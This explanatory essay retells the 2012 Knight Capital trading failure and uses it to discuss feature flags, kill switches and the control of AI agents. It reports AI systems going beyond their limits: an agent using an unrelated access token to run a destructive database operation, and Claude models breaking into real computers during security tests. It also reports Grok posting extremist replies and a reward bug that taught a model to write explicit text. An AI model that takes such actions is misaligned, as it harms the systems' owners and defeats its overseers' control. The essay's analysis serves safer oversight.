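# The Knight Capital failure of 2012 and its lessons for old switches and kill switches in AI agents

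## Feature flags, kill switches and AI agents

A feature flag is a stored value that software reads while running to decide which code or behaviour to use. A kill switch is a control whose only purpose is to stop all or part of a running system quickly. Engineers often build both from the same parts, and an operator may see them on the same screen, but they fail in different ways. On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital reused an old feature flag in new trading software and lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. Software engineers still tell the story as a warning about neglected flags. It may also apply to AI agents, a newer kind of system in which an AI model is connected to tools so that it can take a series of actions with little or no human approval of each. Agents edit files, send emails and change databases, and the people who run them need ways to limit and stop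 them.

### What a feature flag does

Suppose an online shop has a new checkout page. The developers keep both versions in the program and let a flag choose between them:

```
if flag("use_new_checkout") is on:
    show the new checkout
else:
    show the old checkout
```

The flag's value is stored outside these lines, in a settings file, a database or a service that many machines read, so an operator can change it without rewriting the program. Hodgson (2017) explains in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* that this separates putting code on live machines from letting customers use it. The shop can install the new page with the flag off, then turn it on for staff, then for 1% of customers, then for everybody. If the new page has problems, turning the flag off restores the old one.

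A feature flag is stored as a name with "on" or "off" beside it, and the code that reads it determines what it does. Machines running different code can therefore respond differently to the same value. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the SEC, the US securities regulator, set out its findings, Knight's new code reused a flag that had once started a function called Power Peg. Seven of eight servers had the new code and handled the flagged orders correctly. A technician had missed the eighth, where the same flag started Power Peg. Nobody could have discovered this difference by looking at the flag, because an operator also has to know which code each machine is running to know what a flag will do.

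### Four controls that look alike

The flag in the checkout example is a temporary release flag, which should be removed once its feature is safely in use. Hodgson gives such flags a week or two. *Feature flags*, the documentation for the flag service Unleash, lists a default lifetime of 40 days. GitLab, a platform for building and releasing software, allows two months for the type of flag its developers use most.

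A permanent operating switch adjusts a system during normal operation. Hodgson describes an online retailer that could turn off many non-critical parts of its purchasing pages just before a popular product went on sale, to reduce the load on its machines. The shop could keep selling with those parts on or off. GitLab allows these switches to stay indefinitely if someone checks every 12 months whether they are still needed. A control that turns off a non-essential feature under load is an operating switch because both of its positions are normal, though Hodgson and Unleash both call it a "kill switch".

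Permissions and credentials control who may do what. A permission is a rule that the system checks before acting, such as one that lets an agent read customer records but not delete them. A credential is a password, key or token that an outside service requires before it will act. If the agent's software malfunctions, it may skip the permission check, but a bank that has cancelled the agent's token will still refuse the payment.

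A kill switch has the narrowest job. Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues note in *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that such controls are already widespread and standardised in industrial safety, where automatic systems halt a refinery or chemical plant when they detect hazardous conditions. An AI kill switch can cut the power to one chip or to a whole data centre, though cutting it to a data centre will also stop a great deal of unrelated work.

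A control can move from one of these uses to another. Hodgson gives the hypothetical example of a panel of recommended products whose flag is used first for release, then for an experiment, and finally as a switch for periods of heavy load. Hodgson recommends changing who manages the flag, and how, each time its use changes. Otherwise, operators may come to rely in emergencies on a release flag that nobody tested as an emergency control.

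### When the control is missing or unreadable

A program will eventually fail to read a control, because somebody has deleted it or the network is down, and will have to act without it. OpenFeature, an open standard for reading flags, requires the programmer to include a default value in every request. OpenFeature's *Evaluation API* returns that default after any error, and also when the flag service has not yet started or has failed beyond recovery. A default that a programmer chose without much thought may therefore determine how the system behaves during a serious failure.

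A release flag should usually default to the old behaviour. Hodgson recommends that "off" always mean the existing behaviour and "on" the new one. At GitLab, a flag with no definition causes an error during development and testing, and counts as off in the live product. But a flag can be missing either because nobody has created it yet or because the team finished the release and deleted it, and in the second case the new behaviour is correct. GitLab has this problem with outside programs, such as code editor extensions, that customers may be slow to update. It tells the developers of those programs to treat the flag as on once the release is final.

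No default setting for an operating switch is safe in every system. If a program cannot read the switch, it can reasonably use either the normal running setting or the last value it successfully read, depending on the system. If it cannot read a permission, however, it should not act. Credentials enforce this rule without extra programming, because the outside service rejects requests without them.

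A kill switch should stop the agent if the switch itself fails, so the wording of its flag matters. Suppose a flag is named "stop the agent" and has the usual default of off. If the flag service goes down, the agent's software reads "off" and the agent keeps running, at a time when nobody can use the switch. If the flag is instead named "the agent may run", with the same default, the same failure halts the agent. The drawback is that every outage of the flag service also stops the agents, which may be acceptable for an agent that transfers money but too disruptive for one that sorts documents.

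### Dormant, stale and repurposed

Old controls cause trouble in three main ways.

A dormant switch is a control that nobody uses on purpose any more but that can still change what the system does. Suppose a shop used a feature flag to run a two-for-one offer three years ago. Staff turned the flag off when the offer ended but left the code in the system. Turning the flag on today would revive the offer, with prices and tax rules that nobody has checked since.

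A stale switch is a control that no longer does what its operators believe it does. For example, suppose an office has a tick-box for sending marketing emails, and its developers move the emails to a new program that does not read the box. When staff untick it, the emails still go out. Vendors of flag services use "stale" differently. In Unleash, it marks a flag as due for removal. In CloudBees' *flag status*, it means that software has read the flag during the past week and got the same value every time. A flag can be stale in either vendor's sense and still do what its operators expect.

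A repurposed flag is an existing flag that developers give a new meaning instead of deleting it and creating a new one. The makers of a phone app might use a flag to test a new search page, then reuse it for a new payment screen. When they turn the flag on for the payment screen, customers who have not updated the app get the abandoned search page. GitLab avoids a version of this problem when it changes how it stores formatted text. It introduces each change to a growing percentage of cases under a new flag, because a percentage left over on an old flag would carry into the next change. Unleash warns that even a new flag can reactivate old code if it has the same name as a deleted flag that the code still refers to.

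Knight's flag was dormant after the company stopped using Power Peg in 2003, and developers repurposed it for the 2012 software. It was stale on the eighth server, where staff believed it would start the new function but it still started Power Peg.

Leftover flags are common even where developers mean to remove them. Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, traced the flags in GitLab and in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The median flag lasted 185 days in GitLab and 734 days in Kubernetes. Kubernetes had 5 flags at the start of 2017 and 155 by the summer of 2025, because developers added flags faster than they removed them. Many of those 155 were surely in proper use, but flags that stay in the code can become dormant switches.

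### An AI agent as a loop

An ordinary chatbot produces text and leaves any action to the reader. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products, required an agent, among other things, to make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its own tools, and be able to change things on a computer as well as read them.

An AI agent is a loop that combines a model, instructions, tools and permissions. Anthropic describes this loop in the documentation for its agent-building kit. The model receives the instructions, the list of tools and the conversation so far, and answers with text or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the surrounding software checks that the permissions allow that use, runs the tool, and adds the result to the conversation, which goes back to the model. The loop repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool.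 In Anthropic's example, a user asks in one sentence for a repair to some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports success.

A person can intervene in this loop at several points. Before a tool runs, the software can wait for approval, or an automatic check can reject the request. Rejection doesn't necessarily stop the agent, because the model receives the refusal as another result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Limits on the number of rounds or on spending end the loop, although spending can exceed its limit because the software learns the cost of a response only after it arrives. Anthropic also provides an interrupt that stops the model while it is working. Outside the loop, somebody can cancel the agent's credentials or shut down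 the machine. None of these steps reverses what the agent has already done.

An instruction to the model is not a dependable stop control. When a conversation grows too long, Anthropic's software replaces the older part with a summary, which may omit a rule that the user typed at the beginning. Rules that must last belong in a file that the software sends with every request, but the model may still not follow them. A permission check runs outside the model and can block a tool call.

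In AI Engineer's *Agents Need Feature Flags* (2026), the write-up of a conference talk, the engineer Sachin Gupta proposes separate flags for an agent's instructions, tools, choice of model, memory and degree of independence, along with a kill switch for the whole agent and one for each tool. Gupta's main condition is that work already under way must check the switch at its next decision point. If the software checks the switch only when a session begins, turning the agent off stops future sessions but leaves the current one running. Similarly, if an agent starts other agents that call their tools directly without checking the switch, they keep running after the parent stops.

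Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied. They found none for four others, all of which could work unattended. On some business platforms, users could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. The study relied on public documents and did not test the controls, so those described for the 20 agents may not work.

### From a switch that starts to a switch that stops

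Knight's flag turned a feature on, so it was not a kill switch, and the damage came from what it started. What can we learn from it about controls that turn an agent off?

Like a feature flag, a kill switch in software is usually a stored value that has no effect except through the code that reads it. That code may sit unused for months while engineers change everything around it. Gupta warns in the AI Engineer talk that a kill switch can work on the day a team adds it and fail after a later change to the system's settings. The operators of such a stale switch still believe it works. A flag that starts the wrong thing produces orders, emails or deletions that somebody may notice, but a broken kill switch produces nothing and looks just like a working one until somebody needs it. Whether flags and kill switches are similar enough for lessons from a stockbroker's order system to apply to an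 AI agent depends on how Knight's flag came to have two meanings and on why the firm took 45 minutes to stop the orders.

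## What happened at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Most of what outsiders know about Knight's failure comes from the settlement the SEC published in October 2013. It is a legal document with limits as evidence, but it gives a detailed sequence of events that begins nine years before the loss.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares in 2011 and 2012. Some of that trading went through SMARS, the firm's automated order router. SMARS received "parent" orders from Knight's other systems and, depending on where shares were available, sent one or more "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues. A parent order to buy 1,000 shares might become four child orders for 250 each. Once the 1,000 shares had been bought, the router had to stop sending child orders, because any more would buy shares that no customer had asked for and Knight would have to pay for them.

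### Power Peg, 2003 to 2005

Power Peg, a function inside SMARS, once had a working stopping rule. A counter added up the shares traded through its child orders, and Power Peg stopped sending child orders when the total reached the size of the parent order.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 the firm's developers moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS's sequence of steps, apparently because they wanted to use it in another application. The move cut Power Peg off from its own stopping rule. In outline, the function changed from this:

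```
repeat:
    send a child order
    add the shares traded to the total
    if the total has reached the size of the parent order: stop
```

to this:

```
repeat:
    send a child order
```

Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change. The fault caused no errors for the next seven years because Power Peg never ran. Knight could have tested every part of SMARS that it used without discovering the fault.

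### New code on seven of eight servers

In the summer of 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was preparing its Retail Liquidity Program, a pilot scheme that offered individual investors slightly better prices. The SEC approved the scheme on 3 July and the exchange planned to start it on 1 August, so a broker that wanted to take part from the first day had four weeks after the approval to get ready. Knight also had a commercial reason to pay attention, because the scheme could draw business away from the firm, according to Knight Capital Group's annual report for 2012 (*Form 10-K*). It is not known whether the start date hurried the developers.

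Knight wrote new code for SMARS to handle orders in the scheme, and planned to delete Power Peg and replace it with this code. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, which was safe only if every server received the new code.

At Knight, each order arrived at a server with the flag already attached, whereas in the online shop example an operator sets a value once and every machine reads it.

Knight began installing the new code on Friday 27 July, a few servers at a time over successive days. Nobody checked the work of the technician who missed the eighth server. Knight had no written procedure for installing code on SMARS, although other groups at the firm had them for their own systems. This left a mixed-version fleet, in which one server ran older code than the rest. Engineers often install software in stages so that problems show up before most machines are affected. Here the stages could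 reveal very little, because the exchange's scheme had not started and there was presumably no reason for customers' orders to carry the flag.

Knight gave a different installation date. In a quarterly filing reprinted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), the firm attributed the trouble to software it had installed "that day", 1 August. The SEC's later, more detailed account is probably more accurate. Knight may have been counting from the day it first used the software.

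### 97 e-mails before the opening

The first sign of trouble came before the market opened. At 8:01 a.m., as SMARS processed some customers' orders for pre-market trading under the new scheme, another of Knight's systems began sending automatic e-mails to a group of staff. The e-mails referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30.

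Nobody acted on these messages. Knight had not set them up as alerts, and the people who received them did not generally read them as they came in. The wording can't have helped. The messages named a function that Knight had abandoned in 2003, which would have alarmed somebody who knew the history, but anybody else could easily have taken "disabled" to mean that the system had dealt with the matter.

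The SEC blamed the same missed installation for both the early orders that produced the e-mails and the later orders that caused the losses. It did not explain why Power Peg rejected some orders before the market opened but ran for others afterward.

### Power Peg restarts

When the market opened at 9:30, Power Peg began sending child orders in rapid succession from the eighth server. Without its counter, it could not detect when to stop. Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

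Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as trading started. Duncan Niederauer, chief executive of the New York Stock Exchange, said the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening bell, according to Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012), in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*. They also reported that some Knight employees had sent alarmed messages to their managers.

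Finding the cause took much longer. Staff looked through eight sets of software before they understood what had happened, according to two people briefed on the matter and cited in Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked To Dormant Software*. The "eight sets" may be a garbled reference to the eight servers. SMARS stayed connected to the market and kept trading while staff searched.

### Why removing the new code made things worse

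During the search, Knight's staff tried a rollback, which means returning a system to an earlier version. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been working correctly. Incoming orders then started Power Peg on those seven servers too.

The four combinations of code and flag show why:

| | Order arrives without the flag | Order arrives with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Server has the old code** | Power Peg does not start | Power Peg starts and keeps sending child orders |
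| **Server has the new code** | The new function does not start | The new function starts and handles the order correctly |

The SEC described only the flagged orders. The other column follows from what the flag was for.

Through the end of July, no flagged orders arrived, so a server with the old code was as harmless as one with the new code. On 1 August customers' orders began to carry the flag. Seven servers had the new code, which put them in the bottom right cell of the table, and one still had the old code, which put it in the top right. The staff then removed the new code from the seven while flagged orders were still coming in, which moved them to the top right cell too. If SMARS spread its orders evenly across the servers, the share of new flagged orders going to Power Peg rose from one in eight to all of them.

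The staff presumably wanted to return to the previous day's setup, which had worked. That setup had the old code and no flagged orders, but the rollback restored only the code. Knight would also have had to remove the flag from incoming orders. Even then, Power Peg might have kept sending child orders for customer orders it had already received. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the orders whatever the cause, without anyone needing to know about Power Peg.

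Knight's staff understandably tried the rollback first, because the trouble had started on the first morning the new software was in use. The software seemed the obvious cause, but it was working correctly on seven of the eight servers. John Allspaw, an engineer who specialises in how organisations respond to outages, defended the rollback in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013). He asked whether it would be surprising for someone who had just released new code, and then learned of a problem, to go back to the last version that worked.

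How much damage the rollback added is unclear. The SEC did not say when it happened or how many extra trades it caused. The SEC described the 212 parent orders that Power Peg processed as orders Knight had received before the market opened, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the rollback caused "additional incoming parent orders" to start Power Peg. Nanex, a market data analysis firm, saw sudden drops in trading at 9:48 and 9:52 and interpreted them as restarts of Knight's system, in an analysis that Durden reposted on the financial site ZeroHedge. One of the drops could have been the rollback, but that is a guess.

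The end of the episode is just as poorly documented. The SEC said it lasted about 45 minutes but did not describe what stopped the orders. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues analyzed exchange data and found that trading volume peaked at 9:58, at about six times its recent average, then fell sharply and was almost back to normal by 10:15. The heaviest trading may therefore have ended somewhat before the 45 minutes were up.

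### The size of the loss

Those 212 parent orders were small orders from individual investors. In trying to fill them, SMARS made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. It averaged about 19,000 trades per customer order and 1,500 trades a second. An SEC press release (2013) refers to more than 4 million orders, but the settlement counts 4 million "executions", meaning completed trades, and gives the number of child orders only as "millions".

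By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74 it had a short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. Knight's own trading had pushed prices in the wrong direction for both kinds of position. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the episode. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reported that shares in Wizzard Software rose above $14, after closing at $3.50 the night before. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) attributed the loss to Knight driving many prices up by buying, then having to sell the same shares at lower prices.

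Published accounts give several figures for the loss, mainly because they date from different times:

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| About $440 million | Knight's statement on 2 August 2012, the day after the failure |
| $461.1 million | Knight's results for the third quarter, published in October 2012 |
| $457.6 million | The trading loss alone, in Knight's annual report for 2012 |
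| $468.1 million | The trading loss plus related legal and professional costs, in the same annual report |
| Over $460 million | The SEC's settlement, October 2013 |

The $440 million figure is still common because the first news reports used it. Knight Capital Group (2012) described it as approximate and before tax. The SEC's figure of over $460 million, which it attributed entirely to the unwanted shares, is slightly higher than Knight's final figure for the trading loss. The difference is too small to affect anything that follows.

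Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days. On 6 August a group of investors rescued the company with $400 million, in exchange for stock they could convert into about 73% of it. In July 2013 Knight merged with Getco, a trading firm that was one of those investors.

### What could have stopped it

The missed server caused the failure, but several ordinary safeguards could have prevented the $460 million loss or kept it small. The SEC found that each of them was missing or disconnected.

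Knight had some chances to catch the problem before the market opened. If it had retested Power Peg in 2005, it could have found that the function no longer stopped. A second technician could have noticed the missed server simply by checking which code each machine was running. If the 97 e-mails had gone to a system that somebody monitored, Knight would have had up to an hour and a half to investigate.

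Once trading began, the most important missing safeguard was a comparison between the orders entering SMARS and the orders leaving it. Knight had several checks for mistaken orders, but they all ran before an order reached the router, so they could catch a customer's typing error but not an error that SMARS itself created. A check on outgoing orders would have worked without any information about flags or old code. It would only have had to compare quantities, such as the 1,000 shares a customer wanted and the 50,000 SMARS was trying to buy.

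Knight did have a price cap, which prevented SMARS from trading at more than 9.5% away from the best market price at the time it received the order. The cap did not cover orders for the exchange's opening auction that arrived before the market opened, so it did not apply to the 212 orders. Even if it had applied, it would not have limited the number of trades.

The unwanted shares collected in an internal account, the 33 Account, where Knight put trades that its systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could block an order, and the final positions were more than 3,000 times the limit. The account also held shares from other sources, so the people who saw it growing could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

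Knight's staff were watching the account on a monitoring tool called PMON, which showed trades only after they had happened. PMON produced no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display limits, so staff had to remember that the account's limit was $2 million. It also fell behind and showed wrong figures when trading was heavy, as it was that morning.

The staff also had no procedure for this kind of emergency. Knight relied mainly on its technology team that morning, but nobody had told the team when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The engineers tried to diagnose and repair the system while it was still live, and the losses grew every minute.

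Automatic stops were already known in the industry and at Knight. Howard Tai, an expert on high-speed trading, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that every firm where he had worked had an "automatic kill switch" as a last resort. The SEC recorded in a footnote that one of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies, which halted trading when losses or gains passed a set limit. So the firm knew how to build such a control but had not put one on SMARS.

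One reason may be how Knight reviewed its safeguards. When a new rule on brokers' access to the markets came into force in 2011, the compliance department and technical staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Because they checked only those controls and did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, the review could not identify any that were missing.

Knight had also had a smaller accident less than a year before. In October 2011 it ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery using made-up data. On Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using the test data to produce automatic price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a checklist. These were sensible repairs to that one system, and the second was a kind of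 automatic stop. But Knight did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders with nothing to halt them.

### How far to trust the SEC's account

The SEC's account has a weakness in that no court tested the evidence and Knight never published a detailed account of its own. Knight agreed to the settlement, which included a $12 million penalty, "without admitting or denying the findings".

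Other evidence supports the central claim. The day after the failure, Knight confirmed that the problem came from installing trading software. Later that month, Bloomberg News reported that the new program had accidentally reactivated an old set of software. Its two sources were anonymous, and their claim that the old software multiplied trades by a thousand doesn't match the SEC's description. But they were right about the reactivation, and they cannot have taken it from the SEC, whose settlement with Knight came more than a year later.

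Allspaw's criticism on Kitchen Soap goes beyond whether the facts are correct. A regulator compares what a firm did with what the rules required, while an accident investigator tries to find out why people's actions made sense to them at the time, because only then can anyone prevent a repetition. Allspaw argues that the settlement is full of statements about what Knight failed to do, which do not explain what its staff did. The settlement does not explain what made the technician confident that all eight servers had the new code, whether the "Power Peg disabled" e-mails had ever appeared before, whether their recipients had any reason to trust them, or why the team thought a rollback would help.

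Allspaw also objected to the standard of judgement. The rule required controls that were "reasonably designed", and Knight presumably thought on 31 July that its controls were. If the accident is the only evidence that they were unreasonable, they are being judged by the outcome alone. Allspaw asked whether readers would judge Knight's precautions as harshly if it had lost $1,000. Allspaw (2019) compared Knight with the New York Stock Exchange, which halted its own trading in July 2015 after finding a fault. Critics said the exchange had overreacted, whereas they had blamed Knight for carrying on, and in both cases they already knew the outcome.

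A reader who commented on the 2013 post as "JC" disagreed, arguing that nobody needed hindsight to know that an order router should have limits, because the SEC had required them on brokers' orders in 2010. Allspaw replied that the rule was imprecise because it left each firm to decide what was "appropriate".

JC's objection is convincing about the 33 Account. Knight had set the $2 million limit itself, and anyone who checked before 1 August could have seen that it was not connected to anything. Allspaw is more convincing about the e-mails. Offices get many automatic messages that nobody reads, and these 97 stand out mainly because we know what happened next.

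In *Preventing Crashes*, Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman argue that a proper accident investigation would have done better than the SEC's enforcement case. Berman had spent eleven years at the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air accidents and has no power to punish anyone. They argue that firms treat an enforcement case as a punishment, cooperate as little as they must, and then fix only the details the regulator named. An independent body could also examine the regulator's own part in an accident. They point to a rule that requires some trading firms to quote prices continuously, which may make those firms reluctant to stop trading when they suspect a fault, a possibility the SEC was unlikely to raise in a case against Knight.

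Richard Cook, a researcher on safety in complex systems, doubted that even an independent inquiry could be neutral. In a comment on Allspaw's post, Cook noted that in experiments, people who know the outcome judge earlier decisions more harshly, even when warned about this bias. Cook added that every investigator picks out the causes that seem worth changing, so reports on air crashes never list gravity as a cause.

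These criticisms apply to some parts of the settlement more than others. Its description of what the software did is specific, fits the earlier press reports, and explains why the rollback failed. Its explanation of why people acted as they did is much weaker, and its claims about what would have prevented the accident fall in between. A careful check of the eighth server would have revealed the old code, but a written procedure does not guarantee that someone will check carefully. The SEC was fairly cautious on this point, writing that such a procedure "could have" averted the events.

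### Was Power Peg a test program?

Many retellings describe Power Peg as an internal test program that Knight had built to lose money on purpose, by buying at the higher of the two prices on offer in the market and selling at the lower one. A teaching handout from Digital AI Finance, for example, describes it as a testing function with this purpose. The settlement does not include this description.

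The idea seems to come from Nanex, which studied the public trading data in the days after the failure and saw what looked like rapid buying at the higher price and selling at the lower. In shares of the energy company Exelon, this happened about 40 times a second and lost around 15 cents on each pair of trades, according to the International Business Times. Nanex said it believed Knight had accidentally released "the Tester", Nanex's name for the software that Knight used in its laboratory to test its new trading program. This was more than a year before the SEC published its findings, and the version of Nanex's account that Durden reposted does not mention Power Peg. Somebody later seems to have attributed the Tester's supposed purpose to Power Peg, the function that the SEC had named.

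The SEC's description of Power Peg suggests that it was a tool for filling real orders rather than a testing program. Knight had used it until 2003, and it counted the shares it traded so that it could stop when a customer's order was complete. The SEC did not describe its purpose in any more detail, so a connection with testing can't be ruled out, and Nanex may have been right about the pattern in the trades even if it was wrong about the cause. But Power Peg could have caused the losses without being built to lose money, because a router that cannot stop buying will drive up the price of whatever it buys.

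The two versions also suggest different precautions. If Power Peg was a test program, Knight's mistake was to leave a dangerous tool on live servers, and other firms could avoid it by keeping such tools in test environments. If the SEC is right, Power Peg was an ordinary function that became dangerous in 2005, when developers changed the code around it and had no reason to think about an unused flag.

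## How far the Knight case applies to AI agents

At Knight, an old function still worked, a change elsewhere set it off, it traded faster than anyone could react, and the losses were permanent. People who cite the case as a warning about AI agents assume, usually without spelling it out, that agents are similar in all four ways:

1. Agents carry dormant switches.
2. A change somewhere else can reactivate one.
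3. The agent then acts faster than people can intervene.
4. Some of the resulting harm cannot be undone.

The warning applies only when all four conditions hold. Reactivating an old switch in an agent whose every action could be reversed would be a nuisance, but not a failure like Knight's. Old switches are easy to find in agents, but documented cases of one being reactivated are harder to find. Agents also work far more slowly than Knight's router, though often with nobody watching.

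### Where an agent's switches sit

An ordinary program's switches are in its code and settings. An agent has those too, but much of what controls it is plain text that the model reads on every round of the agent's loop. A sentence in that text can act as a switch, though people rarely think of it as one.

System instructions are the standing text that an operator sends to the model with every request, and they tend to accumulate. Suppose a shop tells its support agent one December to approve refunds under $200 without asking. In January the shop removes the agent's refund tool but leaves in the instruction, which now does nothing. Two years later another team, which may never have read the instruction, gives the agent a new refund tool, and the instruction takes effect again.

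The model chooses tools by their names and descriptions, because it does not normally see the code behind them. Suppose a tool called "archive customer" used to move records into storage but has deleted them since the database changed. If nobody has updated the description, the model will go on choosing the tool for records that the company wants to keep. Old or unfinished tools can also become available where they shouldn't be. In the AI Engineer talk, Gupta mentions settings that drift until customers can reach a tool meant only for testing.

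An agent's settings also include a model name, and the company that runs the model decides what that name refers to. In May 2025 Google released a new version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, with the date 05-06 in its name. Google wrote in its announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, that the older name, 03-25, "now points to the most recent version" and that developers didn't need to do anything. This was very close to repurposing a flag, since an existing name now had a new meaning.

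Developers described the effects in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's forum. One posted the data that came back from a request for the March model, which listed the May model as the one that had answered. Another's requests had gone from 20 seconds to more than five minutes. A third would have preferred the old name to stop working, because then they would have known at once that their app was down, instead of spending hours working out why it behaved differently. Some replied that Google had never promised to keep preview models stable. That was true, but the others had taken a date in a name to mean that the model would not change. Google later redirected the 05-06 name too, according to a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*

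Developers can at least tell from a name ending in "latest" that the model behind it will change. One of Google's "latest" names switched to a new model on 6 March 2026, according to the AI vendor ModelsLab (2026). The switch that turns a model off can also fail. In July 2025 a user of Cursor, a coding tool with a built-in agent, reported a bug on Cursor's forum, saying the tool still sent requests to Google's 05-06 model after the user had turned that model off. If the user was right, that setting was a stale switch.

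Permissions and credentials often outlast the job they were created for. A conventional program uses the passwords its programmers gave it, but an agent that reads files can find one that everybody has forgotten. In an incident that Gupta calls Pocket OS, an agent reportedly took an already active access token from an unrelated file and used it for a destructive operation on a database.

Some agents store notes from one session for use in later ones. A note that "Maria approves invoices" becomes wrong when Maria leaves the company. Gupta points out that operators have to decide how long such notes last, whose sessions they affect and which users' sessions may write them. A wrong note that lasts indefinitely and reaches every customer can do much more damage than one that disappears when the session ends.

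An agent may also start other agents and give each one a copy of its instructions. If the operator then corrects the parent's instructions, the sub-agents may keep the old copy until they finish, which creates a mixed-version fleet inside a single job. Similarly, Gupta warns that a system that reuses the model's saved responses may return one based on the old instructions after the operator has changed them.

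Several of these examples are hypothetical, and Gupta's incident is second-hand, but the Google redirect is well documented, and a busy agent seems bound to collect old controls. Counting them would be difficult because an outdated sentence looks like any other sentence. Tërnava could trace feature flags through GitLab and Kubernetes because flags have a standard form in the code.

### Retired instructions in Grok

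There is less evidence that a change elsewhere can reactivate an old control. The closest parallel to Power Peg is probably an incident involving Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI's explanation appears at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company had updated some code "upstream" of Grok. The update unexpectedly brought in a set of "deprecated" instructions, meaning ones that xAI had marked as obsolete. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. As a result, xAI said, Grok echoed the extremist views in users' posts.

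If this account is right, the failure closely resembles Knight's. A live system could still reach obsolete material, an update to something else brought that material back, and staff looked for the cause while the system kept running. The update was live for 16 hours in total, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI had noticed the bad replies that morning, so Grok went on posting for roughly three hours or more during the investigation. Even then, it seems to have stopped producing text first and continued generating images for a while, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

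Grok, however, was writing public replies, not carrying out long tasks with tools, so the harm was limited to what it said. The cause was also harder to find than Knight's. Anybody who read Power Peg's code could have seen that it had no stopping rule. With Grok, nobody could tell just by reading its instructions which lines had led it to praise Hitler, so xAI had to experiment with different versions to find them.

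The bigger problem is that xAI's explanation may be wrong or incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had deliberately changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". If that change caused the trouble, the fault lay in a new instruction and the case has little to do with old ones. CBS News quoted Musk giving another reason, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* dismissed the company's account as a flimsy excuse, and noted that the revised instructions still encouraged politically incorrect claims if Grok could support them with evidence.

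Grok is a plausible example of a dormant switch becoming active again, but this relies on xAI's account, and a company would rather blame leftover code than a decision by its owner. The account is specific about the time, the duration and the wording, and both causes could have contributed.

### A reversed sign in 2019

A much older case shows how tidying up code can reverse the effect of a control. Researchers at OpenAI described it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on training language models with human ratings. The training process gave the model a score for each text it wrote, roughly as follows:

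```
score = predicted human rating - penalty for unnatural language
```

While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the whole score. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, because the model would have gained points for unnatural language. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, which turned that part back into a penalty, and the combined effect was this:

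```
score = -(predicted human rating) - penalty for unnatural language
```

The model therefore learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit passages very low marks, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when given an innocent opening to continue. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

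The bug resembles the 2005 change that cut Power Peg off from its stopping rule. It also resembles the case of the 97 e-mails, since the people best placed to notice the problem could not stop it. The paper suggests something like Toyota's Andon cord, which assembly-line workers can pull to stop production, so that any rater could halt a training run that was going wrong.

Nobody had retired the reward, and no old feature came back into use. The model was still in training, with no tools or customers, so the main harm was presumably a wasted training run. This case shows that a control can do the opposite of what its operators intend, but it is weak evidence about dormant switches.

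### Sealed tests with an open connection

In 2026 Anthropic found that several of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) described the first three incidents in July. In September Anthropic (2026) added a fourth and examined the models' behaviour in much more detail.

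Each test gave a model a fictional target to attack and a hidden piece of information to find. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew the connection was open. The earliest incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August.

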